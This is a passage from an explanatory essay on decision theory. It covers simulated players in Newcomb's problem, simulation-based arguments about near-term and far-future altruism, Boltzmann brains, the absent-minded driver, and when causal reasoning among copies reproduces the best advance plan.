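If a simulation cares only about itself and the predictor ends it soon after it decides, neither choice makes any difference to it. Neal therefore says that a player who might be this simulation should decide as if she were the original. Evidential decision theory (EDT) then recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking two, as in the standard game.

With equal credence in being the original and being the simulation, the sums are:

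- CDT: taking both boxes is better by ½ × $1,000 + ½ × $0 = $500.
- EDT, with a 99% accurate predictor: taking one box is better by ½ × $979,000 + ½ × $0 = $489,500.

Lowering her credence in being the original shrinks both figures but reverses neither. With 999 doomed simulations, CDT still favours both boxes, by $1.

A simulation that lived on for decades would still have no selfish reason to prefer one box unless its choice affected how those decades went. Suppose the predictor paid it $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, in money it could spend in its simulated world. A self-interested player who took one box would then lose $1,000 if she were the original and gain $999,000 if she were the simulation, so CDT would favour taking one box. If the original has 50 years in which to enjoy her money, and enjoyment is proportional to time, the simulation would need to live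 only about 18 days for this to hold.

Neal doubts that such selfishness is coherent, since he thinks it would rule out caring about one's own future self. He argues that ethics exists to motivate decisions, which affect only the future, so such selfishness would undermine the egoism it is supposed to express. He also finds it bizarre that a simulation would lack sympathy for someone whose thoughts are nearly identical to its own, when it can never be sure it is not that person.

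An egoist can still reply that a simulation never becomes the original. That reply is less satisfying for a simulation with only seconds to live, because it will not become anyone, while the original will soon be sitting in the same kind of room with the same memories. If a simulated egoist wants her memories and character to continue, as in Armstrong's psychological selfishness, being switched off is about as bad for her as forgetting the last hour, and the original's million is almost as good as her own. If she cares instead about one particular body or stream of experience, she will regard the original as someone else.

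Both attitudes seem coherent. Suppose the predictor lets the simulation choose between an hour of toothache for itself and two hours for the original the next day. A simulation that passed the pain on would be selfish, but its preferences would be consistent. Neal himself describes the embezzlers Alice and Sue as having no concern for each other, even though they are so similar that one's choice is evidence of the other's. He calls them psychopathic but still works out what they should rationally do.

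The simulation's uncertainty about who it is does not require sympathy for the original either. A selfish player who is unsure whether she is the original has a reason to protect the original's money in case it is hers, but no reason to care about the money if it belongs to someone else. Neal has good grounds for thinking that few people would be indifferent to the original, but he has not shown that such indifference is incoherent.

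### The "sim" button in years of life

Neal's advice to decide as if one were the original depends on another of his assumptions, that the player's decision gives her no evidence about whether she is the original. That assumption is false in the "sim" button puzzle, where the original creates 1,000 copies of herself by pressing one of two buttons. Suppose the payoffs are years of life, and each player cares only about how long she will live.

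| | The original lives | Each copy lives |
|---|---|---|
| Presses "sim" | 100 years | 20 years |
| Presses "not sim" | 90 years | 10 years |

As in the original puzzle, EDT recommends "not sim", because a player expects to live about 20 years if she presses "sim" and 90 if she presses "not sim".

Longer lives for the copies would reverse this. If copies who pressed "sim" lived L years, EDT would favour pressing it when:

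(100 + 1,000 × L) ÷ 1,001 > 90

This is true when L is above 89.99. EDT still recommends "not sim" when a copy has 89 years to live, which is not a short life, because the recommendation depends on how the copies' lives compare with the 90 years the original could have had.

CDT recommends "sim" in both cases, as long as a copy also lives longer by pressing it. If copies live 95 years for pressing "sim" and 85 for pressing "not sim", the player gains ten years by pressing "sim", whether or not she is a copy. The extra 75 years that copies receive for pressing "sim" change EDT's advice, but not how many years anyone gains by pressing it.

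If the copies vanish as soon as they choose, whichever button they press, a copy has nothing to gain. By Neal's rule, the player should therefore decide as if she were the original and press "sim" for the extra ten years. CDT also recommends "sim". But under EDT, pressing "sim" is worth 100/1,001 of a year, or about 36 days, while pressing "not sim" is worth 90 years. An evidential theorist can follow Neal's rule only if her choice is not evidence of how many short-lived copies there are.

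### Near benefits and distant ones

Lifespan can also matter to copies that want to help others, because a short-lived copy may not have time to do some kinds of good. Brian Tomasik's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) applied this idea to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can. Some of them believe that nearly all of an act's value lies in its effects over the coming billions of years.

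Tomasik thought that most copies of people alive today might be in fairly short simulations run by advanced civilizations, since one long simulation takes as much computing power as many short ones. An act that helps people soon would help them in all these simulations, but an act aimed at the distant future succeeds only in worlds that last that long.

Suppose there are N short-lived copies for each long-lived agent and their choices are linked, so that all of them do the same thing. Each can produce a benefit x now or work towards a later benefit y, which only the long-lived agent's world will last long enough to receive. If they all choose the near benefit, the total is (N + 1)x. If they all choose the later one, the total is y. The near benefit is better when:

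(N + 1)x > y

With 999 copies, the later benefit has to be more than 1,000 times as large to be worth choosing.

A causal theorist who doesn't count her copies' actions as effects of her own choice arrives at the same threshold. Her credence in being the long-lived agent is 1/(N + 1), so she compares a certain near benefit of x with a later benefit whose expected value is y/(N + 1). Tomasik did a fuller calculation both ways and got the same ratio. But an agent who multiplies the near benefit by the number of copies and also discounts the later benefit because she is probably a copy mistakenly counts the copies twice, like the voters in the green rooms.

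Tomasik's estimate of how many times better it is to work for the far future has the form:

T × D ÷ (e + F)

He measured amounts of experience in years of life, weighted by how rich a being's mental life is.

- T is how much more important it is to influence a year of future experience than a year of present experience, because future minds may feel more intensely and be easier to influence. He set it at 10,000.
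- D is a discount for the difficulty of doing good in the distant future, which he set at 1/1,000. A factor of ten allows for people's poor judgement of long-term effects, and a factor of 100 for later generations who may undo what we do.
- F is the proportion of all the experience created by advanced civilizations that belongs to detailed simulations of planets about to colonize space. He set it at one in a million.
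- e is the amount of experience on Earth in the next century or two, divided by the amount that an average civilization will go on to create. He thought this might be less than 10⁻³⁰.

The result is 10⁷, so by Tomasik's figures, working for the far future is still about ten million times better than working for the near term. Without simulations, F would be zero and the ratio would be at least 10³¹. His argument therefore removes most of the far future's apparent advantage but doesn't reverse it. He offered the figures as rough guesses and said that other plausible inputs could favour the near term.

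More simulations alone could not do that, because F cannot be greater than 1, and even at 1, Tomasik's values of T and D would leave a ratio of 10. T or D would also have to be lower. Tomasik thinks T would be closer to 1 if advanced civilizations ran most of their simulations for scientific purposes. If T were exactly 1 and D were unchanged, near-term work would be better if F were above one in a thousand.

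Assuming a larger future does not help the far-future view either. A civilization with more computing power has more at stake in its future, but it also creates more short-lived copies if it spends a fixed proportion of that power on simulating its past.

### The higher stakes of long-lived worlds

Critics in later online discussions replied that nobody can be sure of living in a short simulation. They argued that if there is more than a tiny chance that our world is long-lived, its enormous stakes should dominate the decision. Tomasik quotes Michael Vassar's version of this reply, which says that a man who thinks he is Napoleon should act like Napoleon, even if everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution, because his actions matter a great deal if he is right.

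Tomasik answered that this works only for someone who regards herself as a single copy. If her decision determines what all her copies do, the stakes of near-term help are also enormous, because she gives it in so many simulations.

His finding that the two methods give the same ratio holds if the agent knows how many copies there are, but the methods can disagree if she does not. Suppose the near benefit is worth 1 and the later one is worth a million. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that no short-lived copies exist and a 99% chance that there are a trillion for each long-lived agent.

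| | Near benefit | Later benefit |
|---|---|---|
| All the copies' choices counted together | About 990 billion | 1 million |
| One copy's own choice, for a halfer | 1 | About 10,000 |
| One copy's own choice, for a thirder | 1 | About 0.000001 |

The halfer remains about 1% confident that she is the only agent of her kind, and a 1% chance of a million is worth 10,000. The thirder gives far more weight to the world with a trillion copies and is almost certain that she is one of them. The thirder's calculation favours the near benefit by the same ratio as the calculation for all the copies together. The argument from higher stakes is therefore strongest for a halfer who treats her copies' choices as fixed.

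Another critic thought F should be much lower than one in a million. If the future is worth 10³⁰ times as much as this century, civilizations may spend nearly all their simulated time on the far future rather than on periods like ours. Tomasik had considered an example in which a civilization runs two simulations, each a fifth as long as its own history, and the period before space colonization contains only 10⁻²⁰ of the experience in each. F would then be about 10⁻²⁰, and by his other figures, working for the far future would be 10²¹ times better.

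He thought it unreasonable to be confident that F is so small. Most companies and computer processes are short-lived, and he expected the same of simulations. Simulations run inside other simulations would also have to be shorter or simpler, because each level has less computing power than the one above it. These analogies give some reason to expect many short simulations, but they are weak evidence about what an unknown civilization would want to learn.

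A participant in another discussion compared the value of securing the future with the value of saving lives in simulations. If future civilizations could create 10⁵⁰ lives, and there were a 0.1% chance that they would spend 0.01% of that capacity on simulating their ancestors, the expected number of simulated lives would be 10⁴³. With 10¹² lives in each simulation, every good deed done now would happen about 10³¹ times. An act with more than a one in 10¹⁹ chance of securing the whole future would do more good, in expectation, than saving one life in each of those simulations.

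Tomasik's multiplication also assumes that helping 1,000 identical people does 1,000 times as much good as helping one. Someone who thinks identical experiences count only once would divide the value of near-term help by 1,000. Tomasik rejects this view, partly because of an argument from Bostrom. In an infinite universe, every possible brain state probably exists somewhere already, so if duplicates counted for nothing, causing pain would do no harm.

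Even near-term help takes time to arrive. Tomasik counts only simulations that last at least a few decades and contain most of the animals on Earth. He quotes an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which a future civilization simulates a party at the turn of the millennium so that one guest can attend. The simulation lasts one night and includes little beyond the building. A guest who gave money to a distant charity would help nobody in that simulation, because the recipients would not exist and the night would end before the money could reach them.

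CDT and EDT can again recommend different choices in the selfish version of this dilemma. The online post *Is Our Universe A Newcomb's Paradox Simulation?* discusses whether people who suspect they are simulated should enjoy themselves or work for the long-term future. It suggests that choosing long-term work is evidence of being simulated, for much the same reason as in the afterlife argument.

CDT and EDT can disagree about what to do, though a commenter thought they would agree. A selfish person who slightly prefers long-term work to idle pleasure is in much the same position as the woman at the "sim" button. Under CDT, she should do the work, but under EDT, she should avoid it if choosing it is strong enough evidence that her world will soon end.

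### Boltzmann brains

The shortest-lived copies in this literature are Boltzmann brains. Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, defines them as randomly formed configurations of matter that are conscious, at least briefly. According to some theories that cosmologists take seriously, the universe is so large that random fluctuations will produce countless duplicates or near-duplicates of any given person.

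Armstrong asked whether someone with such duplicates should make herself happy so that they would be happy too. If a brain has time for only one decision before it vanishes, the decision makes no difference to it. Armstrong therefore required that the brain last for at least a second or so and that its later experiences follow from what it decides. A brain that decides to cheer up gains nothing if random events then cause it pain.

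He thought that brains produced by quantum fluctuations were generally very short-lived. He also thought, with less certainty, that what happened in them did not follow from what they had decided. A much rarer kind might live long, orderly lives inside randomly formed simulations.

A Boltzmann brain that lasts ten seconds has almost no effect on anything except its own happiness. Suppose a person can gain ten seconds' worth of happiness now by daydreaming, but will lose 60 seconds' worth later if she is an ordinary human. She gains 10 if she is a Boltzmann brain and loses a net 50 if she is not. Under CDT, she should daydream only if her credence in being a Boltzmann brain is above 5/6.

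If she instead treats the brains' choices as linked to hers and values everyone's happiness, she should daydream if there are more than five such brains for each human like her. The two thresholds match, since with five brains per human, 5/6 of these beings are brains. Armstrong pointed out that the second method can favour the brains even when the agent is nearly certain she is not one of them, because it can also count brains that make the same decision without being her copies.

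However, Armstrong did not recommend being happy all the time. Random events determine which brains exist, so a person who becomes happier only changes which of them count as copies of her, not how many happy brains there are. In his view, her choice makes a difference only when the brains are going through the same reasoning, so she should cheer herself up for their sake only while she is thinking about Boltzmann brains. He admitted that this might seem perverse.

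One commenter thought the restriction was mistaken, arguing that if some patterns of thought are more common among random brains, and hers is probably one of them, then her choice settles what the largest group does and she should always think happy thoughts. But another commenter observed that random brains are not usually rational. Choices are linked only if the same reasoning produces the same result, and a brain that matches hers for an instant may have nothing in its structure that would make it match in the next.

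A person also needs to decide how seriously to take the possibility that she is a Boltzmann brain. Several philosophers and physicists have worried that no answer is stable. If she becomes confident that she is one because cosmology seems to show it, she should conclude that her memories of learning cosmology are random and worthless as evidence. But if she is confident that she is not one, she should trust the cosmology, which suggests that most beings with her experiences are Boltzmann brains.

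Elga argues that the instability is an illusion. His main comparison is a person who takes a pill from a bottle that she believes contains aspirin. She then reads the label, which names the drug Labelscramble and warns that it makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. If she trusts her eyes, she should conclude that she has taken a drug that makes her eyes untrustworthy. What she should believe depends on how likely she was to see those words under each explanation:

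- If she is certain that the bottle has the right label and that Labelscramble is the only thing that could affect her vision, she should be certain that she has taken it.
- If a large number of strange explanations are about equally good, such as another drug, a mislabelled bottle or failing eyesight, she should believe that something strange is happening but give little credence to any one explanation.
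- If Labelscramble causes people to see 100 random characters, she almost certainly has not taken it, because the chance of those characters forming a readable drug label is minute. A mislabelled bottle is a far better explanation.

In each case, her final credence is stable. In the first case, she can believe without contradiction that her eyes are unreliable but happen to be right this time, because her reason for concluding this does not depend on her ability to read labels.

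The third case matters most for Boltzmann brains. Elga discusses an argument by Don Page and by Sinan Dogramaci and Miriam Schoenfield that random brains could have a far wider range of experiences than humans do. Any particular human-like experience is then much more likely for a human in a small universe than for a random brain in a large one. Suppose a person's total evidence had a probability of 10⁻²⁰ on the first hypothesis and 10⁻³⁰ on the second. If she initially considered the two equally likely, the odds that she was human would be ten billion to one. She should conclude that the universe is small, even though the cosmological evidence seems to show that it is large.

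That calculation assumes a principle like the one Elga used for Dr. Evil, under which she must be confident that she is a Boltzmann brain if the universe is large. If the principle is false, she can believe that she is an ordinary human in a large universe, and there is still no instability. Elga finds only one pattern of assumptions under which she should be confident that she is a Boltzmann brain, and he considers it implausible. Her evidence would have to be vastly more probable if she were such a brain than under any rival explanation. Even then, her belief would be stable, because her reason for it would not depend on trusting her memories.

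This defence does not help a player who may be a predictor's simulation. The predictor designs the simulation to have the same thoughts as the original, so her experiences are about as likely if she is the simulation as if she is the original. She can dismiss the idea that she is a Boltzmann brain because such brains are random, not because they are short-lived.

### Counting people or moments

Lifespan might affect an agent's credence more directly, by making the agent more likely to be the original. Bostrom proposed that people should reason as if they were random members of some class of observers. Tomasik's online essay *Anthropics without Reference Classes* says that Bostrom later refined this rule to apply to observer-moments, brief stretches of an observer's life. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom mentions the related possibility of giving long-lived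 observers proportionately more weight, but sets it aside by imagining observers similar enough to be weighted equally.

Suppose an original will live for another 50 years and each of 999 copies will live for one day. If the player counts people, her credence in being the original is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. If she counts moments, the original has about 18,262 days and the copies have 999 between them, so her credence is 18,262 ÷ 19,261, or about 95%.

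When each of the 1,000 players faces the choice only once, 0.1% is the right figure. A player who is facing the choice knows that she is not in any of the later years when the original remembers having made it. Someone who counts moments instead of players should count only the moments that the player could be in. Each player has one moment of decision, so this method also gives 0.1%.

Otherwise, the players would accept bets that lose them money as a group. Suppose each player can buy, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if she is the original. If each had a credence of 95% that she was the original, they would all buy one. Together they would spend $900 and win back $1.

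The error can also reverse CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem. Suppose all 1,000 players want the original to have the money, and the predictor reads one of the 999 simulations at random.

| | Credence in being the original | CDT's gain from taking one box |
|---|---|---|
| Counting people | 0.1% | $999 |
| Counting all moments of life | About 95% | About −$896 |

In the second row, the player expects to lose about $948 because she is probably the original, and to gain only about $52 from the small chance that she is the simulation the predictor reads.

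For the same reason, Neal is correct to give equal credence to being the original and being the simulation, although the original may live for decades and the simulation for only an hour or so. Tomasik's estimate counts years of experience, but only for people who think they are living on Earth before space colonization. The billions of years that may follow for the real Earth do not increase anyone's credence that she lives on it.

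Counting moments would be right if the original faced the choice every day of her life and forgot it each night, while each copy faced it once. A player who found the boxes in front of her would then be on one of 19,261 possible occasions, 18,262 of which belonged to the original. Sleeping Beauty is a small example. She is the only person in the story, but she faces the question twice if the coin lands tails, and thirders count both wakings.

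The time each player spends thinking does not matter in the same way. If the original deliberates for an hour and the simulation for a minute, a player who is still deliberating might reasonably think she is more likely to be the original. But each player makes only one decision, so a policy of betting on being the original when deciding would be right half the time.

*Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption*, an online post, applies the same contrast between being a random observer and making a random observation to the doomsday argument, which treats our place in human history as evidence that humanity will end fairly soon. The post claims that the argument becomes much sharper if it counts observations. The doomsday argument involves no choice between acts that each observer performs once, so the reason for counting people in Newcomb's problem does not settle whether to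 count people or observations here.

### Stalling for time

Withholding an answer would be pointless in the standard version of Newcomb's problem, but it could prolong a simulated player's life. In one online discussion of the problem, the predictor tells the player that it is either simulating her now or has already predicted her choice. A participant thought that anyone who believed this would stop caring about the money and try to keep her answer from the predictor, because she would have at least a 50% chance of being switched off once she answered.

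If a self-interested player delays her choice by an hour, she gets another hour of life if she is the simulation and waits an hour longer for her money if she is the original. If she thinks the two are equally likely, stalling is worthwhile when the extra hour would benefit her more as the simulation than the wait would hurt her as the original. The same is true an hour later, so she might stall indefinitely. CDT and EDT agree about this, because the delay benefits her directly and she doesn't care what the other player does. But stalling gives her no reason to prefer one box or two when she answers.

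The predictor can prevent this by setting a deadline. If the simulation will end after an hour whether or not it answers, it gains nothing by staying silent, and the earlier advice to decide as if one were the original applies again. The predictor needs some limit anyway, because it has to fill the boxes before the original starts deliberating. Neal mentions that the predictor could slow down time for the original instead of using a fast computer, for example with a strong gravitational field, but he calls such methods utterly impractical.

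Suppose the predictor ends the simulation as soon as the simulation answers, or after an hour without an answer, in which case it leaves the opaque box empty. A simulation that stalls to gain the full hour costs the original a million dollars. If the simulation values each dollar the original receives at a tenth of a cent, it should stall only if the extra time is worth more than $1,000 to it. A simulation that cares only about the original's money should answer within the hour.

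If the simulation has one hour to choose and the original has two, anyone still deliberating after the first hour can infer that she is the original. A player might plan to wait until then and take both boxes, since her choice could no longer affect the prediction. But a simulation following the same plan would never answer, so the predictor would leave the opaque box empty and the original would get only $1,000. If both players want the original to have the money, CDT recommends taking one box during the first hour, because doing so loses $1,000 if the player is the original but secures $1 million for the original if she is the simulation.

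People who suspect that their world is a simulation have similar options. According to a comment on *Is Our Universe A Newcomb’s Paradox Simulation?*, Hanson advised them to live more for today, to be entertaining and to keep the famous people around them happy. Being entertaining is a way of stalling if the simulators keep a world running because they enjoy watching it. It is of little use to an agent in a predictor's simulation, which is run to answer one question.

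Other acts might end a simulation sooner. *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* develops a way to calculate the expected value of physics experiments that could reveal whether our universe is a simulation, given the risk that they would cause someone to end it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that our world is simulated, and a 1% chance that an experiment would end it if it is. A person with 50 years to live would lose an average of 0.1 × 0.01 × 50 years, or about 18 days. If a simulated world would have ended in a year anyway, the expected loss would be about nine hours.

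## When separate choices reproduce the best advance plan, 1997 to 2024

In Neal's game with three simulations, players who choose separately can follow the best advance plan, but they can also settle on taking both boxes. Game theorists had already found a similar difficulty in a problem about a driver who forgets which exits he has passed. The driver faces the same choice twice and cannot tell the occasions apart, so he is in much the same position as two copies who want the same thing.

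### The forgetful driver

The economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagined a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. He knows that when he reaches an exit, he will not be able to tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

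If he cannot randomize, he can plan to leave at every exit, which gets him 0, or to continue at every exit, which gets him 1, so he should plan to continue. But when he reaches an exit with this plan, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, so leaving seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. He now wants to change his plan, although he has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences are the same. The new reasoning is also unstable, because if he concludes that he leaves at every exit, he must be at the first one, and he should continue.

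He can do better by randomizing. A driver who tosses a coin at each exit expects 1.25. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth:

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

This is greatest when p is 2/3, and the plan is then worth 4/3.

Suppose he adopts this plan and reaches an exit. Over many nights, he would reach the first exit every time and the second two-thirds of the time. He divides his credence in that ratio, giving 3/5 to being at the first exit and 2/5 to being at the second.

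- Leaving is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.
- Continuing from the first exit brings him to the second, where he will leave with probability 1/3, so it is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. Continuing from the second exit is worth 1. The average is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

The two acts are worth the same, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Both figures are higher than the 4/3 he expected in the bar because he faces two exits on the nights when he gets past the first one, and those nights are better than average.

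This is causal reasoning, because the driver asks what his present choice will change and treats his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. Piccione and Rubinstein also considered a driver who assumes that he will follow whatever rule he adopts now at any later exit. With a credence of 3/5 in being at the first exit, he would want to continue with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3. The only plan he could keep to is continuing with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 in advance. He gives his behaviour at the second exit too much weight, because he counts it once for the possibility that he is already there and again for the possibility that he is at the first exit and deciding ahead. The copies in the green rooms made a similar mistake when each of them claimed the whole group's winnings.

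Piccione and Rubinstein found both ways of reasoning intuitive and thought neither was always valid, but they had no doubt that a driver who could commit to the best plan should do so. In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry replied that there was no paradox, because the considerations that matter in the bar and on the road are different but consistent.

### A general result for exact copies

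The driver's credences follow a rule that Cooper and colleagues call Generalised Thirding, because it extends the thirder's answer to Sleeping Beauty. A person's credence in being in a particular position is:

expected number of times anyone is in that position ÷ expected number of times anyone is in any position that looks the same

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that an agent with these credences who expects to follow the best advance plan on every other occasion never has a causal reason to depart from it. They assumed that each occasion has its own random device, so the result of the driver's coin toss at one exit does not determine the result at the other.

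The driver's case shows why this is true. If he continues with probability p, he reaches 1 + p exits on average, and his credences are 1/(1 + p) for the first and p/(1 + p) for the second. The amount he expects to gain by continuing instead of leaving is:

(4 − 6p) ÷ (1 + p)

The numerator, 4 − 6p, is the rate at which the plan's value, 4p − 3p², rises as p increases. The denominator is the average number of exits he reaches. If he had a reason to continue more often, the numerator would be positive, and a slightly higher p would have made a better plan. He therefore has no reason to change the best plan. The general proof works the same way. A small change of plan alters behaviour in every position, and its effect on the plan's value is the sum of the effects of making the change in each position separately, weighted by the chance of being there.

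The division fails if the plan never leads to the situation, since the denominator is then zero. This is one reason *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) recommends that teams and AI agents judge each possible change by its effect on the plan's value as calculated in advance.

The result also holds when the decision-maker is a group of agents rather than a single forgetful person. Piccione and Rubinstein mention J. R. Isbell's 1957 interpretation, in which the decision-maker is an organization of many agents who act on different occasions but have the same interests. Copies who all want the original to have the money are such an organization. In Neal's game with three simulations, the slope of the original's expected winnings is 6p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − $1,000. Dividing this slope by four, the number of players, gives exactly the gain that a causal theorist calculates as one of those players.

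The result depends on the driver's credences, however. On the same plan, a halfer would have a credence of 2/3 in being at the first exit: 1/3 for the nights that end there, plus half of the 2/3 for the nights when he reaches both. Leaving would then be worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he would want to continue more often. A causal halfer would keep to his plan only if it had him continue about 74% of the time. That plan is worth 1.32 in advance, compared with 1.33 for the best plan.

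He can lose more than that in other games. In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a person is offered a bet once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. The bet pays $1.10 after heads and costs $1 after tails. A halfer accepts every time, so he has an even chance of winning $1.10 once or losing $1 twice, and he loses 45 cents on average.

Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proved that in additive games such as this one, where the payoffs from separate occasions add up, a causal thirder always maximizes her expected payout as calculated in advance, but a causal halfer sometimes does not. Conitzer did not think this settled who is right about Sleeping Beauty, because people can make odd choices for reasons unrelated to their beliefs.

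A halfer can also avoid the loss by changing her decision theory. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) pairs a form of halfing with evidential decision theory (EDT), under which the driver assumes that he will behave the same way at both exits. A halfer gives each possible night its original probability, so at the exit he calculates the same value as he did in the bar, 4p − 3p², and chooses p = 2/3. Halfing therefore works with evidential reasoning, as thirding does with causal reasoning.

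### Why causal reasoning also allows worse plans

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2022), in *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?*, worked out exactly which plans a causal thirder can keep to. As Cooper and colleagues restate the result, causal decision theory (CDT) allows a plan π if and only if, for every act a:

∂E[u | π] / ∂π(a) ≤ 0

Here E[u | π] is the plan's expected value in advance. The condition means that, to a first approximation, shifting a little probability towards any act would not raise that value. The best plan always meets this condition, but other plans can too, because it covers only small changes to a plan. These other plans might be the best among similar plans, or even the worst among them.

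*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* relates the best advance plans to the highest points of a polynomial, and the plans that CDT allows to its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points, where no small permitted change brings a first-order improvement. Evidential halfers do better because they can compare distant plans, but if they face two situations that they can tell apart, they can change their behaviour in only one at a time, holding it fixed in the other.

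In Neal's game, always taking both boxes leaves the original richer than taking one box slightly more often would, though it is not the best plan overall. Taking one box about once in 6,000 times leaves the original poorest, yet the players have no causal reason to change that plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein gave a simpler case, in which a person chooses left or right, forgets which, and chooses again. Choosing right both times is best, but a person who expects to choose left the other time does no better by choosing right this time.

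The theorem therefore shows that separate copies can follow the best plan, not that they will. If the original chooses the plan before being copied and each copy trusts the others to follow it, no copy has a reason to break it. Copies who never made a plan might settle on any plan that CDT allows.

At least one such plan exists if the copies can randomize. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extended the approach to games with several forgetful players and proved that every finite game has at least one stable pattern of this kind. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how well several algorithms find good plans on 61 problems with forgetful agents, including some about testing AI agents in simulation.

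### A predictor who is sometimes wrong

These results cover exact copies, but many versions of Newcomb's problem have a less accurate predictor. Cooper and colleagues asked whether a player could treat any such predictor as if it ran simulations of her, and so reach the best advance plan by causal reasoning.

Their simplest example is a predictor that is right 75% of the time. The player can imagine that it tosses a fair coin. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the opaque box and is right half the time. On tails, it simulates her and is always right. The average accuracy is ½ × 50% + ½ × 100%, or 75%.

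The situation now resembles Sleeping Beauty's, with one player after heads and two after tails. A halfer's credence in being the simulation is 1/4, and a thirder's is 1/3. With the same possible gain and loss as in Neal's game, CDT favours one box for both:

- Halfer: ¼ × $1,000,000 − ¾ × $1,000 = $249,250
- Thirder: ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

Planning to take one box is worth $499,000 more in advance than planning to take both, and the game has 1.5 players on average. Dividing $499,000 by 1.5 gives exactly the thirder's figure.

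Halfers and thirders disagree here only when the predictor's accuracy is between 50.05% and about 50.1%. The range is also narrow when a simulation is merely suspected.

The simulation is only a way of modelling this predictor's errors, and the real predictor may not run one. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the player should perhaps still give some credence to being the prediction, because whether she identifies with something might depend only on how it behaves, and an accurate prediction "behaves" as she does. Neal would reject this, since he recommends taking both boxes when the prediction involves no conscious simulation. The mathematics only shows which choices follow from the credences, so it doesn't resolve this disagreement.

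### Dorothea and Theodora

The coin model works because the chance that the predictor fills the box rises linearly with the probability that the player takes one box. Cooper and colleagues designed a twin prisoner's dilemma in which the connection is more complicated.

Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to stay silent (cooperate) or testify against the other (defect). Theodora takes a drug that stops her from forming memories, and she wakes twice and faces the decision each time. If she defects either time, she counts as having defected. Each twin cares only about her own sentence.

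| Dorothea's payoff | Theodora cooperates on both wakings | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Dorothea may randomize. She believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each waking with probability:

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora is thus less decisive than her sister Dorothea. She cooperates with probability 1/6 when Dorothea never cooperates, 1/2 when Dorothea cooperates half the time, and 5/6 when Dorothea always cooperates.

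The same numbers would result if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea on each waking and copied the majority's choice with probability 5/6. Two wakings would give six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea's credence that she is the real one is 1/7.

If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2, whatever Theodora does. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when three things happen:

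1. The other two simulations on that waking split, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p).
2. Theodora follows the majority where she would otherwise have gone against it. Changing the majority raises her chance of cooperating from 1/6 to 5/6, or by 2/3.
3. Theodora also cooperates on her other waking, which has a probability of F(p).

The real Dorothea then gains 3. The causal gain from cooperating is therefore:

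6/7 × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − 1/7 × 2

This is −2/7 if Dorothea always cooperates or always defects, because the other simulations then never split. It is zero when p is about 0.36 or 0.88. She can compare plans by their payoff in advance, which is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)².

| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Does CDT allow it? | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 2.08 |
| 0.36 | Yes | 1.68 (the worst plan) |
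| 0.88 | Yes | 2.19 (the best plan) |
| 1 | No | 2.08 |

CDT allows the best plan, as the theorem requires, but it also allows constant defection and the worst plan, which is to cooperate 36% of the time. The worst plan is unstable, because if Dorothea expected to cooperate slightly more often than that, she would have reason to always cooperate, and if slightly less often, to never cooperate.

### Three conditions

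Cooper and colleagues call anything that responds to the agent's plan a dependant, and they call F, which gives the dependant's behaviour for each plan, the dependence function. How smoothly F varies determines which of their methods is available. With two acts, the conditions are:

| Method | Condition in words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| An exact simulation model | The dependant's behaviour depends only on how many of N independent simulations choose each act | F(p) = Σ gₖ × P(k of N simulations cooperate), with every gₖ between 0 and 1 |
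| A series of closer and closer simulation models | F has no jumps | F(p′) → F(p) as p′ → p |
| Their general rule for credences | F has no jumps or corners | F(p + ε) = F(p) + εF′(p) + o(ε), where o(ε) shrinks faster than ε |

In the first row, gₖ is the probability that the dependant cooperates when k of the simulations do. For Theodora, N is 3, and gₖ is 1/6 when k is 0 or 1 and 5/6 when k is 2 or 3. In general, an exact model exists if and only if F and the probability of each of the dependant's acts can be written as polynomials with no negative coefficients in the probabilities of the agent's acts.

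Some simple polynomials fail this test. Suppose a dependant cooperated with probability 4p(1 − p), which is 0 when the agent always defects and 1 when she cooperates half the time. To get the 0, the dependant must defect whenever all N simulations defect. But if the agent cooperates half the time, all N simulations will sometimes defect, so the dependant cannot be certain to cooperate.

In the approximate method, the dependant runs N simulations and behaves as F prescribes for the fraction that cooperate. As N grows, this behaviour approaches F, provided F has no jumps. CDT allows the best plans for each approximate game, and these plans approach the best plans for the real game.

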